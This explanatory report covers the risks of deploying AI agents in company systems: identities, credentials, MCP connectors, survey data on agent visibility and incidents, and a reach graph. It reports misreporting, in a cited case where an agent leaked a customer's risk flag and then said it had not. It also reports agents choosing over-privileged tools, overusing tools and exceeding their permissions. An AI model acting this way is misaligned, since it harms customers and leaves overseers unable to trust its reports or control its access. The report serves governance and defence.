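# AI agents inside company networks: the risks of deploying them before knowing what they can reach and do

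## What an AI agent is and how it acts inside a company's systems

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over several steps, towards a goal. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, lists managing calendars, analysing security data and deploying software as likely uses in large organisations. All of these require access to the company's own systems, such as its mail, files, code and databases, and in some cases its payments. The organisation that runs an agent in its own systems is the deployer, whether it built the agent or bought it, and it decides what access to grant. To decide well, it has to know what the agent could reach and what it could do there. Both depend on underlying technical infrastructure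 that is easy to overlook.

### Agents, chatbots and scripts

A chatbot only produces text. If someone asks it how to pay a supplier, it lists the steps and the person carries them out. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, writes that "you become its hands". An agent carries out the steps itself, which saves work but also removes the person who might have noticed a mistake in one of them.

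A script is a program whose author fixed every step in advance. Robotic process automation (RPA), an older technique familiar in finance departments, is a script that works through screens made for people. It opens the accounting package, clicks the buttons a clerk would click and types into the same fields, in the same order every time. If an invoice has an unfamiliar layout, the RPA program halts or copies the wrong number. Scripts and RPA programs hold passwords and keys too, sometimes very powerful ones. An agent differs from them because a model chooses its next step, not because it has access. Liu (2026) makes this distinction in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*: in a fixed workflow, the developer writes the sequence of steps in code, whereas with an agent, the developer writes the conditions under which the model may choose its own sequence.

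Many systems mix the two. A payment script might call a language model to read the total off a scanned invoice, then continue through its fixed steps. That script is not an agent in the sense used here, because the model only supplies a number and does not choose the next step.

A deployer can read a script to learn what it will do, but can't read an agent's steps in advance, because the agent starts with an instruction and a list of tools and chooses its steps as it runs. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it asks the user whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, which was not part of the task. The agent in this example asks first, but whether a given agent asks or simply opens the drive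 depends on its model, its instructions and the checks around it.

### An invoice agent

Take a manufacturer that receives about 400 supplier invoices a month. Most arrive by email, and clerks scan the paper ones into a folder. The company deploys an agent to read each invoice, match it to a known supplier and prepare the payment, so that a clerk only has to check the result and release the money. The agent has four permissions, a permission being access that someone has explicitly granted:

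| Permission | Why the agent has it |
|---|---|
| Read the accounts-payable mailbox | Invoices and suppliers' questions arrive there |
| Read the invoice folder | Scanned paper invoices sit there |
| Read the vendor list | It holds each supplier's name, terms and bank details |
| Create draft payments | A clerk reviews each draft and releases it |

What the agent could get to from these four, its reach, may be larger than the table suggests.

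The head of accounts payable owns the agent. She is accountable for its purpose, who may use it and when to retire it, while an engineer in the finance systems team keeps it running. Microsoft's documentation for its identity service, Entra, instead calls the technical administrator the "owner" and the person with business accountability the "sponsor". Whatever the titles, two people hold separate jobs, and a company that has filled only the technical one has nobody to decide whether the agent should exist.

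### One cycle, step by step

An agent works by repeating a short cycle. For the invoice agent it goes like this:

1. An event or a person supplies the goal. Here a new email arrives, and the standing instruction is to prepare a draft payment for every valid invoice.
2. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles what the model will read: the instructions, a description of each tool, a record of the steps so far, and the email. Apart from its training, the model has nothing else to go on.
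3. The model picks an action. It produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, for instance a search of the vendor list for "Harlow Packaging". At this point nothing has happened outside the model.
4. The harness compares the proposed action with its rules. It may let the action through, block it, or hold it until a person approves. If the action goes ahead, the harness attaches a credential (a secret that shows which account is asking) and sends the request.
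5. The vendor database checks the credential, checks that the account may read vendor records, and returns an answer. The request carries no reason with it, so a sensible lookup and a foolish one look identical at this end.
6. The harness adds the answer to the record. The model reads the record again, with the new line in it, and picks the next action.

Suppose the search finds no Harlow Packaging. A script would stop with an error. The agent may search the mailbox for earlier invoices, find that the supplier trades under a second name, look that name up and draft the payment. Or it may give up and flag the invoice for a clerk. The Australian Signals Directorate warns, in guidance it wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, that identical prompts can lead to different actions. Models generate their output with some randomness,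 and the surrounding data changes.

The cycle ends when the model marks the task as done, when a person has to step in, or when the agent reaches a limit on the number of steps. Liu found such a limit in every harness reviewed, though the limits varied considerably. Without one, an agent that is no longer making progress can keep running until someone notices the charges.

Much of what people credit to the model in fact happens in the harness. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5, a model long since obsolete, went from 48.1% to 95.1% on a set of short programming problems once developers put it inside a loop that let it work iteratively. Short programming problems are a long way from office work, and nobody should expect a jump of that size from an invoice agent. Still, the result carries a lesson for procurement: a company that has vetted a model has not vetted the agents built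 on it. Two agents with the same model can differ in their tools, in which actions need approval and in what records they keep. (Usage varies. Anthropic reserves "harness" for the instructions and guardrails and counts the tools separately. The wider sense, which takes in instructions, tools, memory and checks, suits a deployer better, since all of these are things to ask about before granting access.)

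### Accounts, keys and tokens

Step 4 of the cycle needs a credential, which ties a request to an account. An account is a system's record of a person or program and of what that person or program may do. For credentials, people mostly use passwords, and programs use keys and tokens.

An API key, the simplest kind of credential, is a long string of characters that one program sends with each request to another program's interface (its API). Anyone who has the string can use it, and many keys work until somebody cancels them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that attackers can steal an agent's keys and tokens when these are left unchanged, shared across several agents, or poorly protected.

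OAuth tokens let a person give one program limited access to another without sharing her password. She once had to hand the password over, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems this caused. The program had to store the password, it received far broader access than it needed, and she could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other program too. Under OAuth, she logs in to a service she already trusts and gives her consent there. The service then issues the program a token that specifies what the program may do (its scope) and how long the access lasts. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a customer's stored photos without learning her password. The mechanism is the same when an agent needs access to a mailbox.

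Access tokens expire, but the service can also issue a refresh token, which the program exchanges for new access tokens without the person having to consent again. An agent approved once can therefore stay connected well after the employee has forgotten about it.

### Connectors

A connector is a link that lets an agent use another system. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of agent and system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces these with a common format. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 and later handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. A small program called an MCP server sits in front of a system, such as the accounting package, and gives the agent a list of tools with descriptions. Booth and colleagues explain that the protocol lets an agent discover tools as well as use them, and that it relies on OAuth to authorise access.

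Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, a fourfold rise within the year, and more than 950 MCP servers in the company's own directory. Downloads overstate use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the directory alone shows how little work a new connection now takes. Connectors can reach servers inside a private network as well as public web services. A preview feature called MCP tunnels links Anthropic's models to these private servers without opening the firewall to incoming traffic.

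Under the Model Context Protocol's standard arrangement, each employee authorises each connector separately. In June 2026 the project declared an alternative stable, in which an administrator approves a connector once and employees find it connected when they first log in, with access based on their existing groups and roles. This gives the security team one place to set policy and one audit trail, which the standard arrangement lacks. It also removes the chore of authorising connectors one at a time, which by the project's own account kept most of the available data and tools switched off. An administrator's decision to approve a connector for everyone therefore needs the scrutiny that was previously spread across hundreds of individual decisions, even if employees made those carelessly.

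### Borrowed and separate identities

The account under which an agent acts is its agent identity. Some agents borrow an employee's account, and others have one of their own.

An agent with a borrowed identity carries a particular employee's token and can do at most what she can do. Microsoft calls this delegated access, and it suits an assistant that answers questions in a chat window while she is at her desk. Nobody has to work out a new set of permissions, and an assistant that sees only what its user sees will not show the board's minutes to a trainee. But an employee's account usually opens much more than any one task requires, and a clerk's may hold ten years of mail. If the agent presents only the employee's token, the logs also record its actions as hers. A draft at the internet standards body IETF (2026) would have the agent authenticate as itself and pass along the user's details,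 so that systems can use both to decide on access and can record the user's part in the audit trail. Booth and colleagues ask for comment on how to handle such delegation in practice, among other questions.

An agent with a separate identity has its own account, with permissions that someone chose for it. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry AI security coalition CoSAI, describes two patterns, one of which is agents that run with no active user. These agents need their own accounts because there is no user whose permissions they can borrow. OAuth has long supported this by letting a program obtain a token with its own credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to have a distinct identity with its own keys. Microsoft advises against giving an agent an ordinary employee account, because security rules written for human sign-ins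 work poorly for agents and routine reviews of staff access can cut an agent off by mistake.

An agent with its own account can give people access to data they aren't allowed to open themselves. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that uses company-wide credentials to help a company's developers. A developer who isn't allowed to open a certain code repository can ask the agent to fetch something from it, and the agent can. If the agent had used a token limited to that developer's rights, the request would have failed. When many people ask one agent questions, it is better to limit its access to the rights of whoever is asking, but a narrow account of its own is better for an agent that does one job in the background. The invoice agent works in the background. It has its own account, and the logs record every lookup and draft payment under that account's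 name.

### Four routes into a company

Agents enter a company in four ways, and the route tends to determine who chose their permissions and whether anyone thought carefully about them.

Some agents are features of software the company already has. Microsoft Entra, for example, offers one that reviews a company's sign-in rules. When an administrator enables it, Entra creates an identity that the agent uses to inspect the configuration. The company doesn't buy anything or start a project. Microsoft decides what access the agent needs, and the administrator accepts it.

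Staff build other agents themselves in low-code tools, assembling them from menus and plain-language instructions. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, every new agent automatically receives an identity, can connect to company file stores and databases, and has its creator on record as sponsor. A named sponsor is better than none, but it makes the agent's builder accountable for it, and that person may never have managed a system before and may soon change jobs.

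Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor work on developers' machines, where they read and edit files and run commands. These commands generally have whatever access the machine or the developer's login already has. In one of Goel's scenarios, a coding agent works in a container (a sealed-off software workspace) whose settings include API keys, and every command the agent runs can read them. The agent then has a borrowed identity, even though nobody granted it the keys through a consent screen. A developer can install such an agent in minutes, so a company can easily acquire an unregistered agent, one that runs without the company's approval or knowledge.

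The remaining route is a custom system, which a company's own engineers or a contractor build for one purpose, often on a library such as LangGraph or CrewAI. The builders choose the agent's tools, its identity and the rules in the harness, and they can make the model follow a fixed sequence of steps where auditors or regulators require one. The company makes more of the decisions deliberately this way, but it also has more of them to get right. The invoice agent is a custom system. The finance systems team wrote its instructions, created its account and connected it to the mailbox, the folder, the vendor list and the payment system, and the head of accounts payable approved the four permissions.

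## The gap between adoption and understanding

The head of accounts payable can describe her invoice agent accurately, but she may not know which agents came with the accounting package or which ones the company's developers installed last month.

Measuring adoption and understanding separately helps show whether companies are adopting agents faster than they understand them. Adoption is how many companies run agents and how many agents each one runs. Understanding is how much a company can correctly say about which agents it has, what they can open and what they have done. The main difficulty is checking whether a company's answers are correct, because nearly all the evidence comes from questionnaires, and a person who ticks "very confident" may be wrong. Companies with something to sell also paid for most of the questionnaires.

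### How many companies use agents

Statistical agencies, which draw samples to represent all businesses, find fairly modest use of AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and 37% of those with 250 or more employees. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports 19.2%, three times the figure of two years earlier. Britain's Office for National Statistics found 35% among firms with ten or more employees in June 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable. The American survey now covers AI use "in any business function", while the Canadian one covers only its use in producing goods or delivering services.

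None of the three counts agents. The nearest Canadian category is "virtual agents or chat bots", which would include a plain chatbot on a shop's website. The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, did ask about agents in the telephone survey of 3,500 firms behind its *AI Adoption Research* (2026). In spring 2025, 16% of firms used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about one firm in a hundred. That share has surely risen since, but figures for AI use don't show how many firms use agents.

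The average across all firms also understates AI use at the companies that matter most here. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI, compared with 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance. These large firms have many systems that an agent could reach. Among all adopters, however, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions.

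Commercial surveys give far higher numbers. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey in which 46% of organisations were already expanding agents across several departments and nearly 40% ran more than 20 of them. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, carried out the survey for the security vendor Cequence. The sample explains much of the result. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, all 202 of the IT and security leaders EMA questioned came from organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were already "deploying or evaluating" agents. An Economist Enterprise study that Rubrik supported was narrower still, since all 804 of its respondents had agents running. Surveys like these can describe companies that use agents, but they can't be used to estimate how many companies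 do.

Definitions also inflate the numbers. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 92% of executives reported widespread or moderate use of agents. The question defined agents as systems that act "without human intervention" but gave Microsoft Copilot as an example. Many people use Copilot only to draft emails, and an executive whose staff do just that could honestly have answered yes.

### Whether companies know which agents they have

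The strongest claim comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. It found that 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

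That finding is weaker than the headline, because an agent is no longer unknown once the security team has found it, and teams that search harder will find more agents. Still, it means that in most of these companies somebody had started an agent without the security team's knowledge. The alliance also points to a contradiction, since 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. At least half the sample must have reported both this confidence and the discovery of an unknown agent. Some of them may have been overconfident, but a team that has just found several unknown agents might reasonably feel that its view has improved.

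It is more useful to ask directly whether a company could list its agents, and several surveys did:

- Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers 306 heads of security and similar executives. Of these, 47% were confident that they could identify every agent, and the share falls below 30% if only "strongly agree" counts.
- EMA found that 53% had an automated central inventory, 18% kept one by hand and 28.2% had only partial visibility. As SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports, EMA concluded that 47% could not reliably list their agents. That figure counts every company with a manual list as a failure. A company with eight agents and a careful administrator might do perfectly well with a spreadsheet.
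- Only 23% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders claimed full visibility in a survey by Rubrik's research arm, which IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* summarises. The researchers themselves thought this was probably too high.
- EY (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, surveyed senior executives in the United States. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, gives the details: 202 decision-makers at public companies worth over a billion dollars, of whom 98% had a formal AI policy and 26% admitted that they could not detect unauthorised agents.

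The share of companies without a full picture therefore runs from about a quarter to about three quarters, depending largely on how strict the question is. "Full visibility" is a demanding standard, while failing to detect any unauthorised agent is a serious thing to admit. The lower end is the safer estimate for large companies, and it is high enough to worry about.

It also matters who answers the survey. In Okta's March survey, 90% of executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools. In a survey three months later with the same research firm, fewer than half of the security chiefs could say they knew where all their agents were. The results aren't directly comparable, because the March question was about AI tools in general and the later one was about every agent. Even so, a board that wants to know how well the company understands its agents should probably not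 rely on the executives' impression.

Surveys by two bodies with no product to sell suggest that vendors did not invent the gap between adoption and understanding. The ONS recently began asking firms how extensively they use AI and what share of their staff use it, and larger firms were much more likely to be unsure. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey with the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75% of firms used AI. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of those users had only a "partial understanding" of it. Neither survey is about agents, and the second is two years old.

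### Confidence and actual access

In EMA's survey, 94% of leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. But when asked how they granted access in practice, only 32.7% said they applied least privilege, the rule that an identity gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Another 38.1% gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically, while 7.9% gave broad access that they rarely or never reviewed. Nearly 11% gave an agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9% had no consistent process.

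The 94% combines two answers, "very confident" (48.5%) and "somewhat confident" (45.5%). "Somewhat confident" is a mild claim that a manager who reviews broad access every quarter might make in good faith. Even if every company with least privilege were among the "very confident", about 16% of the sample would be very confident without the practice that would justify it. Counting both answers raises that minimum to 61%. The mismatch is real, but its size depends on how one interprets "somewhat confident". A random sample of 202 would also have a margin of error of about seven points either way, and this sample was probably not random.

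This result deserves more weight than most because both answers come from the same people. A survey that attracts worried companies will overestimate how many companies have a problem, but that bias is less likely to make respondents contradict themselves.

AvePoint, which sells data governance software, surveyed 750 enterprise leaders with Osterman Research. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 82.7% were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorised data access involving AI. Yet 72% of the "very confident" had suffered such an incident within the year, as had 62% of the "extremely confident". Their confidence may still be justified if they fixed the weakness after the incident. The extremely confident were also somewhat less likely to have had an incident, so confidence may be a weak sign of better protection. Judging how weak would require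 the incident rate among the 17.3% who were less confident.

Companies also differ in how quickly they could catch an agent going wrong. In Okta's survey, 95% of executives were confident their organisation could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. EMA found that 32% could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found that only 16% of 445 IT and security professionals were highly confident of detecting threats specific to agents.

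### How many companies have had an incident

Estimates of how many companies have had an incident vary more than any others. In *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"*, Kelly (2026) reports the highest figures for Britain. In a poll by the software company ServiceNow, 88% of firms had had an incident in the past year, and only 36% of those polled could contain one within a day. EMA's question covered any action outside an agent's "intended scope or authorized access", according to TechInformed.

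| Survey | What counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvePoint, 750 enterprise leaders | At least one breach involving agents | 88.4% | IDM |
| ServiceNow, UK security leaders | An agent-related security incident | 88% | Kelly |
| EMA for Cequence, 202 IT and security leaders | An agent acting out of scope, near misses included | 65% | TechInformed |
| Token Security, 418 IT and security professionals | An incident related to an agent | 65% | Cloud Security Alliance |
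| Okta, 292 executives | An AI-related security issue or close call | 58% | Okta |
| Zenity, 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent | 47% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| EY, 202 decision-makers | An AI incident with material negative effects | 36% | Neely |

Some of these words, such as "breach" in AvePoint's survey, can't have their usual meaning. Most security staff use "breach" to mean unauthorised access to data. Even if every one of the less confident companies had suffered such access through AI, the total could not exceed 77%, yet 88.4% reported a breach involving agents alone. Respondents must have also counted incidents that involved no unauthorised access to data.

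The rate falls when surveys count only harmful incidents. Of EMA's 65%, 36 points were near misses and 29 points involved measurable impact, such as data exposure or financial loss. EY's figure for material harm, 36%, is close to EMA's 29 points, although it covers AI of all kinds. In the Token Security survey, however, no respondent reported an incident without material business impact. It would be odd if hundreds of companies had incidents and none were trivial, so the survey question may have made trivial incidents hard to report.

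The Cloud Security Alliance ran both the Zenity survey, in September and November 2025, and the Token survey, in January 2026. Incidents may have become more common over those months, but it is at least as likely that the results differ because the questions were different. In the Zenity release, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions, and 8% said agents never did. But Zenity's chief executive described violations as routine for "9 in 10 organizations", apparently by counting everyone outside the 8% as a yes.

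The claim that most companies have had an agent incident is thus defensible only if suspicions and close calls count. Answers to the better-defined questions suggest that about a third of large companies that already use AI heavily have suffered real harm. Even that figure depends on what respondents know. Only 1% of EMA's sample were unsure whether an agent had ever acted out of scope, but 46% could not easily produce a full record of what an agent had done in the past 30 days, so some of those who reported no incident could not have known whether one had occurred.

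### Who paid for the answers

Each survey's main finding tends to match what its sponsor sells. Token sells tools for discovering agents, and its survey found agents that companies had not known about. Zenity monitors agents as they run, and its survey found agents exceeding their permissions. Rubrik sells a way to undo agents' mistakes, and 88% of its respondents said they could not roll back an agent's actions without disruption. Okta manages identities, and its survey found inconsistent identity controls. EY sells assurance, and its survey found that formal assurance reviews uncovered problems 92% of the time.

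The findings can still be true, but sponsors can influence which questions are asked. The Cloud Security Alliance discloses that both of its sponsors helped write its survey questions. People who answer a survey about agent security may also be more worried about the subject than people who ignore it.

Broad measures of "governance" have a similar weakness. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries and found that only 21% had a mature governance model for agents. It describes mature capabilities as clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and complete audit trails. The remaining companies, roughly 80%, could easily include some with firm limits and decent logs but no live monitoring, so the figure does not mean that four in five companies have no control over their agents.

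### What agents in production do

If agents mostly did small jobs under close supervision, a company would need to know less about them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence that many did, at least in 2025. It draws on a survey of 306 people who build agents, narrowed to 86 systems in live use or pilots, and on interviews with the teams behind 20 deployments. Of the 60 systems with relevant data, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% for fewer than five.

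Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of steps in advance and left the model to complete each one. One system prepares insurance approvals by looking up the coverage, then reviewing medical necessity, then identifying risks. Some teams gave their agents read-only access, so that an agent investigating a fault could write a report but could not change the live system. Others tested an agent's changes in an isolated copy first, or gave the agent the same access rights as the user it served. About half of the systems served the company's own employees, where mistakes did less harm and experts were close by.

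The interviewed teams had thought about what could go wrong, but they put quality and correctness ahead of security and mostly assumed that restrictions such as read-only access would keep their agents secure. Sixty-nine percent of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data. Keeping runs short limits how many steps an agent takes before a person checks on it, but not how much data it can open in those steps. The invoice agent, for example, could search years of old mail for a supplier's second name and still finish in about five steps.

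Pan and colleagues recruited through conferences, an online course and professional networks, and they caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Their sample consists of systems that a team set out to build and was willing to discuss, so it would not include a coding agent that a developer installed on their own. The teams answered between April and November 2025, when their systems used models that the makers have since replaced.

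Later surveys still find people overseeing much of what agents do. In the Token Security survey of January 2026, 53% of organisations let agents work alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and only 13% ran agents fully autonomously. But just 11% automatically blocked an agent's action when it exceeded its scope. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among companies deploying autonomous agents, the share that let agents make some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. More than half were therefore still moving towards less human review, and the one-month drop may reflect who answered as much as any change in companies' views.

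A substantial minority of large companies that use agents, and possibly a majority, cannot list them all. Many also give agents more access than their tasks need while believing they don't. The broader claim that companies are full of unsupervised agents is wrong, or at least premature. The exact percentages are unreliable, and these surveys don't support extending the findings to the small firms that make up most of the economy.

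### Why companies move first

Fear of falling behind is part of the explanation. DSIT followed up its telephone survey with 100 longer interviews, and many of the firms that had adopted AI gave competition as their main reason. One large company called it "imperative to survival". Adopters tended to believe that most businesses were already using AI, but the same research found that only 16% were. Inside companies, the pressure shows up as deadlines. In EY's survey, 47% said their organisation had at some point bypassed governance to meet one. Of the security chiefs Okta surveyed, 48% said their organisation put innovation ahead of security. That rose to 61% in organisations only beginning to discover where they used AI.

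Agents that arrive as features of existing software can also skip procurement, since an administrator may only need to leave a setting unchanged. In DSIT's survey, 59% of firms with AI investment plans intended to embed AI in their existing tools. In Token Security's survey, 40% of respondents said unknown agents had turned up in online software with built-in automation. Buying from outside also makes it harder to know how a system works. A third of the AI uses in the Bank of England's survey came from third parties, up from 17% two years earlier, and Finextra's account links this to firms' limited understanding.

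Staff bring in AI tools themselves, usually for understandable reasons. In an Okta survey of 492 office workers, 52% had used an AI tool without approval. All of the respondents had used AI within the past three months, so the rate in an ordinary workforce is presumably lower, and the tools were not necessarily agents. As reasons, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts, 78% said their team already used the tool and thought it normal, and 57% said approval was too slow or difficult. Only 6% didn't know they needed approval, so reminding everyone of the policy is unlikely to change much. Official figures also suggest, less directly, that staff bring in their own tools. The ONS found that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of firms, and Bonney and colleagues found that workers can use AI at firms that have not adopted it.

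Existing reviews were designed for other things, and a check that is enough for a script covers only a sample of what an agent might do. *The AI risk that few organizations are governing* (Sharma, 2026), an opinion piece by an EY partner, argues that companies built their controls around named employees and registered applications, and that agents fit neither category. EMA's figures are consistent with this. Only 34.2% of organisations check an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action, and the rest rely on periodic reviews or on permissions set once. Security chiefs have the final say on deployment in 15.8% of organisations, compared with 54.5% for chief information or technology officers. In EY's survey, about half of the companies piloting or deploying agents had not updated their governance to cover them.

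Companies often review agents before deploying them. In EMA's survey, 67.8% had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. In AvePoint's, 86% had delayed an agent rollout over security and governance concerns. Companies more often fail to check an agent again once it is running, or once they have lost interest in it. EMA found that organisations had paused or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots, many of which had real credentials that nobody cleaned up afterwards. In the Token Security survey, only 21% had a formal process for retiring an agent.

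## Permission, reach and capability

A company can't tell how much could go wrong from a list of the access it has granted its agents, even if the list is complete. O'Flaherty (2026), in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, distinguishes what an agent is permitted to do from what it can do. Deployers also need to distinguish the systems they meant to open to an agent from those it can reach, because it can often reach others. And they need to distinguish what an agent could do from what it does, because it may never do many of the things it could.

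### Four terms

| Term | Meaning | A question about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Access that someone has explicitly granted to the agent's identity | Which systems did the head of accounts payable approve? |
| Reach | Everything the agent could get to from its permissions, including through stored credentials, shared services and other agents | Which other systems could it enter from those? |
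| Capability | What the model and its harness are able to accomplish with a given reach | Could it find the way in, and do anything once there? |
| Propensity | How often the agent in fact takes a given kind of action under given conditions | When a supplier is missing from the vendor list, how often does it look elsewhere instead of asking a clerk? |

A company can't work out an agent's permissions, reach, capability or behavior from the other three. If two agents have the same permissions but only one can read a folder where somebody has left a password, that one has the larger reach. Two agents with the same reach differ in capability if one has a stronger model, or if only one has a tool for running commands. Two equally capable agents can behave differently because their instructions differ by a single line.

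Usage varies here too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses "permission" for a single allowed operation and "authority" for everything an identity may access or bring about. A "grant" passes part of a user's authority to an agent for one task, and an "approval" is a person's confirmation that allows a sensitive step or widens the grant. It helps to track approvals alongside permissions, because an approval can add a permission without an administrator changing a setting. This happens, for example, when a clerk clicks "yes" after an agent asks to open one more folder.

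### Capability and propensity

A model can identify the right action and then take a different one. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent handling a refund request from a customer whose account carried an internal risk flag. The agent correctly reasoned that the case should go to a supervisor, but it then told the customer about the flag and reported that it had not disclosed it. The paper's reviewers checked a tenth of the runs by hand and thought the agents generally performed well. This one case does not show how often agents act against their own reasoning.

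An agent's propensity can also change while its tools and model stay the same. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that a wide range of mainstream models choose a more powerful tool than the task needs, or switch to one, even when a weaker tool would do. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) then tested eight models in 544 such scenarios, varying only the text the models read. Adding each tool's privilege level to its description cut the choice of over-powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant details in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the agents mainly tried the ordinary tools first and then switched anyway. Combining the privilege levels with an instruction to use least privilege worked best, raising the share of scenarios completed without a risky tool from 18.8%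 to 51.1%. The earlier study simulated its tools, so its rates may not carry over to a company's live systems, but a deployer can easily try adding privilege levels to its own tool descriptions.

*OverAct* (2026) measures how often agents called more tools than the request required, across more than 90,000 runs with seven models. Such overuse was widespread, and it increased as requests became vaguer and, more slowly, as the number of available tools grew. *OverAct* counts any tool beyond the user's literal request as excess, and it separates this standard from what the user would have wanted and from what company policy permits. An extra lookup might please the user but break the policy, so a deployer has to choose a standard before measuring overuse.

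Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction between capability and propensity a mathematical form. For capability they use a standard formula from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

In this formula θ is the model's level of the capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance of success rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More capability always helps. With a propensity such as caution, either too much or too little can spoil the result, so the formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

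P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

θ now stands for the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If the invoice agent is too reluctant to flag invoices, bad drafts pile up for the clerk, and if it flags nearly all of them, it saves her little work. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that capability and propensity together predicted a model's behaviour better than either did alone. They tested this on multiple-choice questions about traits such as risk aversion, which differ considerably from the work of an agent with access to a company's mail.

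### Reach as a graph

The clearest way to work out an agent's reach is to draw a directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). The nodes are identities, credentials and systems. An arrow runs from x to y if holding x gives access to y. The reach of an agent a is every node on a path from it:

R(a) = { v : a path of arrows leads from a to v }

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) draws permissions in much the same way, with an arrow from each user or agent to each resource it may access or influence. A list of an agent's permissions includes only the first arrow of each path, not the later ones through which the agent could reach other resources.

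The invoice agent has four permissions. Suppose an engineer once wrote a script to rename scanned invoices and left it in the invoice folder. The script contains a key to the build server, a machine that tests and installs the company's own software. The build server stores credentials for the customer database and the backup store because its jobs update the database and back it up.

| Step | Arrow | Why it exists | Systems in reach |
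|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent's account → mailbox, invoice folder, vendor list, payment system | The four permissions | 4 |
| 2 | Invoice folder → build-server key | The engineer's script contains the key | 4 |
| 3 | Build-server key → build server | The server accepts anyone who presents the key | 5 |
| 4 | Build server → two stored credentials | Its jobs need them | 5 |
| 5 | Stored credentials → customer database, backup store | Each system accepts its credential | 7 |

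The agent's reach is therefore seven systems, three more than anybody approved. Removing the key from the script removes the arrow in step 2, which all the later steps depend on. The agent's reach then returns to four systems, although its permissions have not changed.

This works only if there is no second path. If the engineer also emailed the key to accounts payable, the mailbox still holds a copy, and cleaning up the script leaves the reach at seven. Cancelling the key at the build server instead removes the arrow in step 3 and disables every copy at once. It may also break any legitimate job that uses the key, so somebody has to check first.

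Counting the systems the agent can reach is crude because it leaves out what the agent can do in each one. The agent can read the vendor list but not change it, whereas the credential for the backup store might let it delete every backup. A more careful graph would label each arrow with the operations it allows.

The graph also describes only a single moment. A computer can easily find every path in a fixed graph, even one with thousands of nodes, but it is much harder to determine what an identity could eventually obtain if it can also change permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) traces this problem to a 1970s model by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who showed that the question is generally difficult to decide unless the system's rules are restricted. As a simple precaution, a deployer can treat an agent that can edit access settings as already reaching everything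 those settings control.

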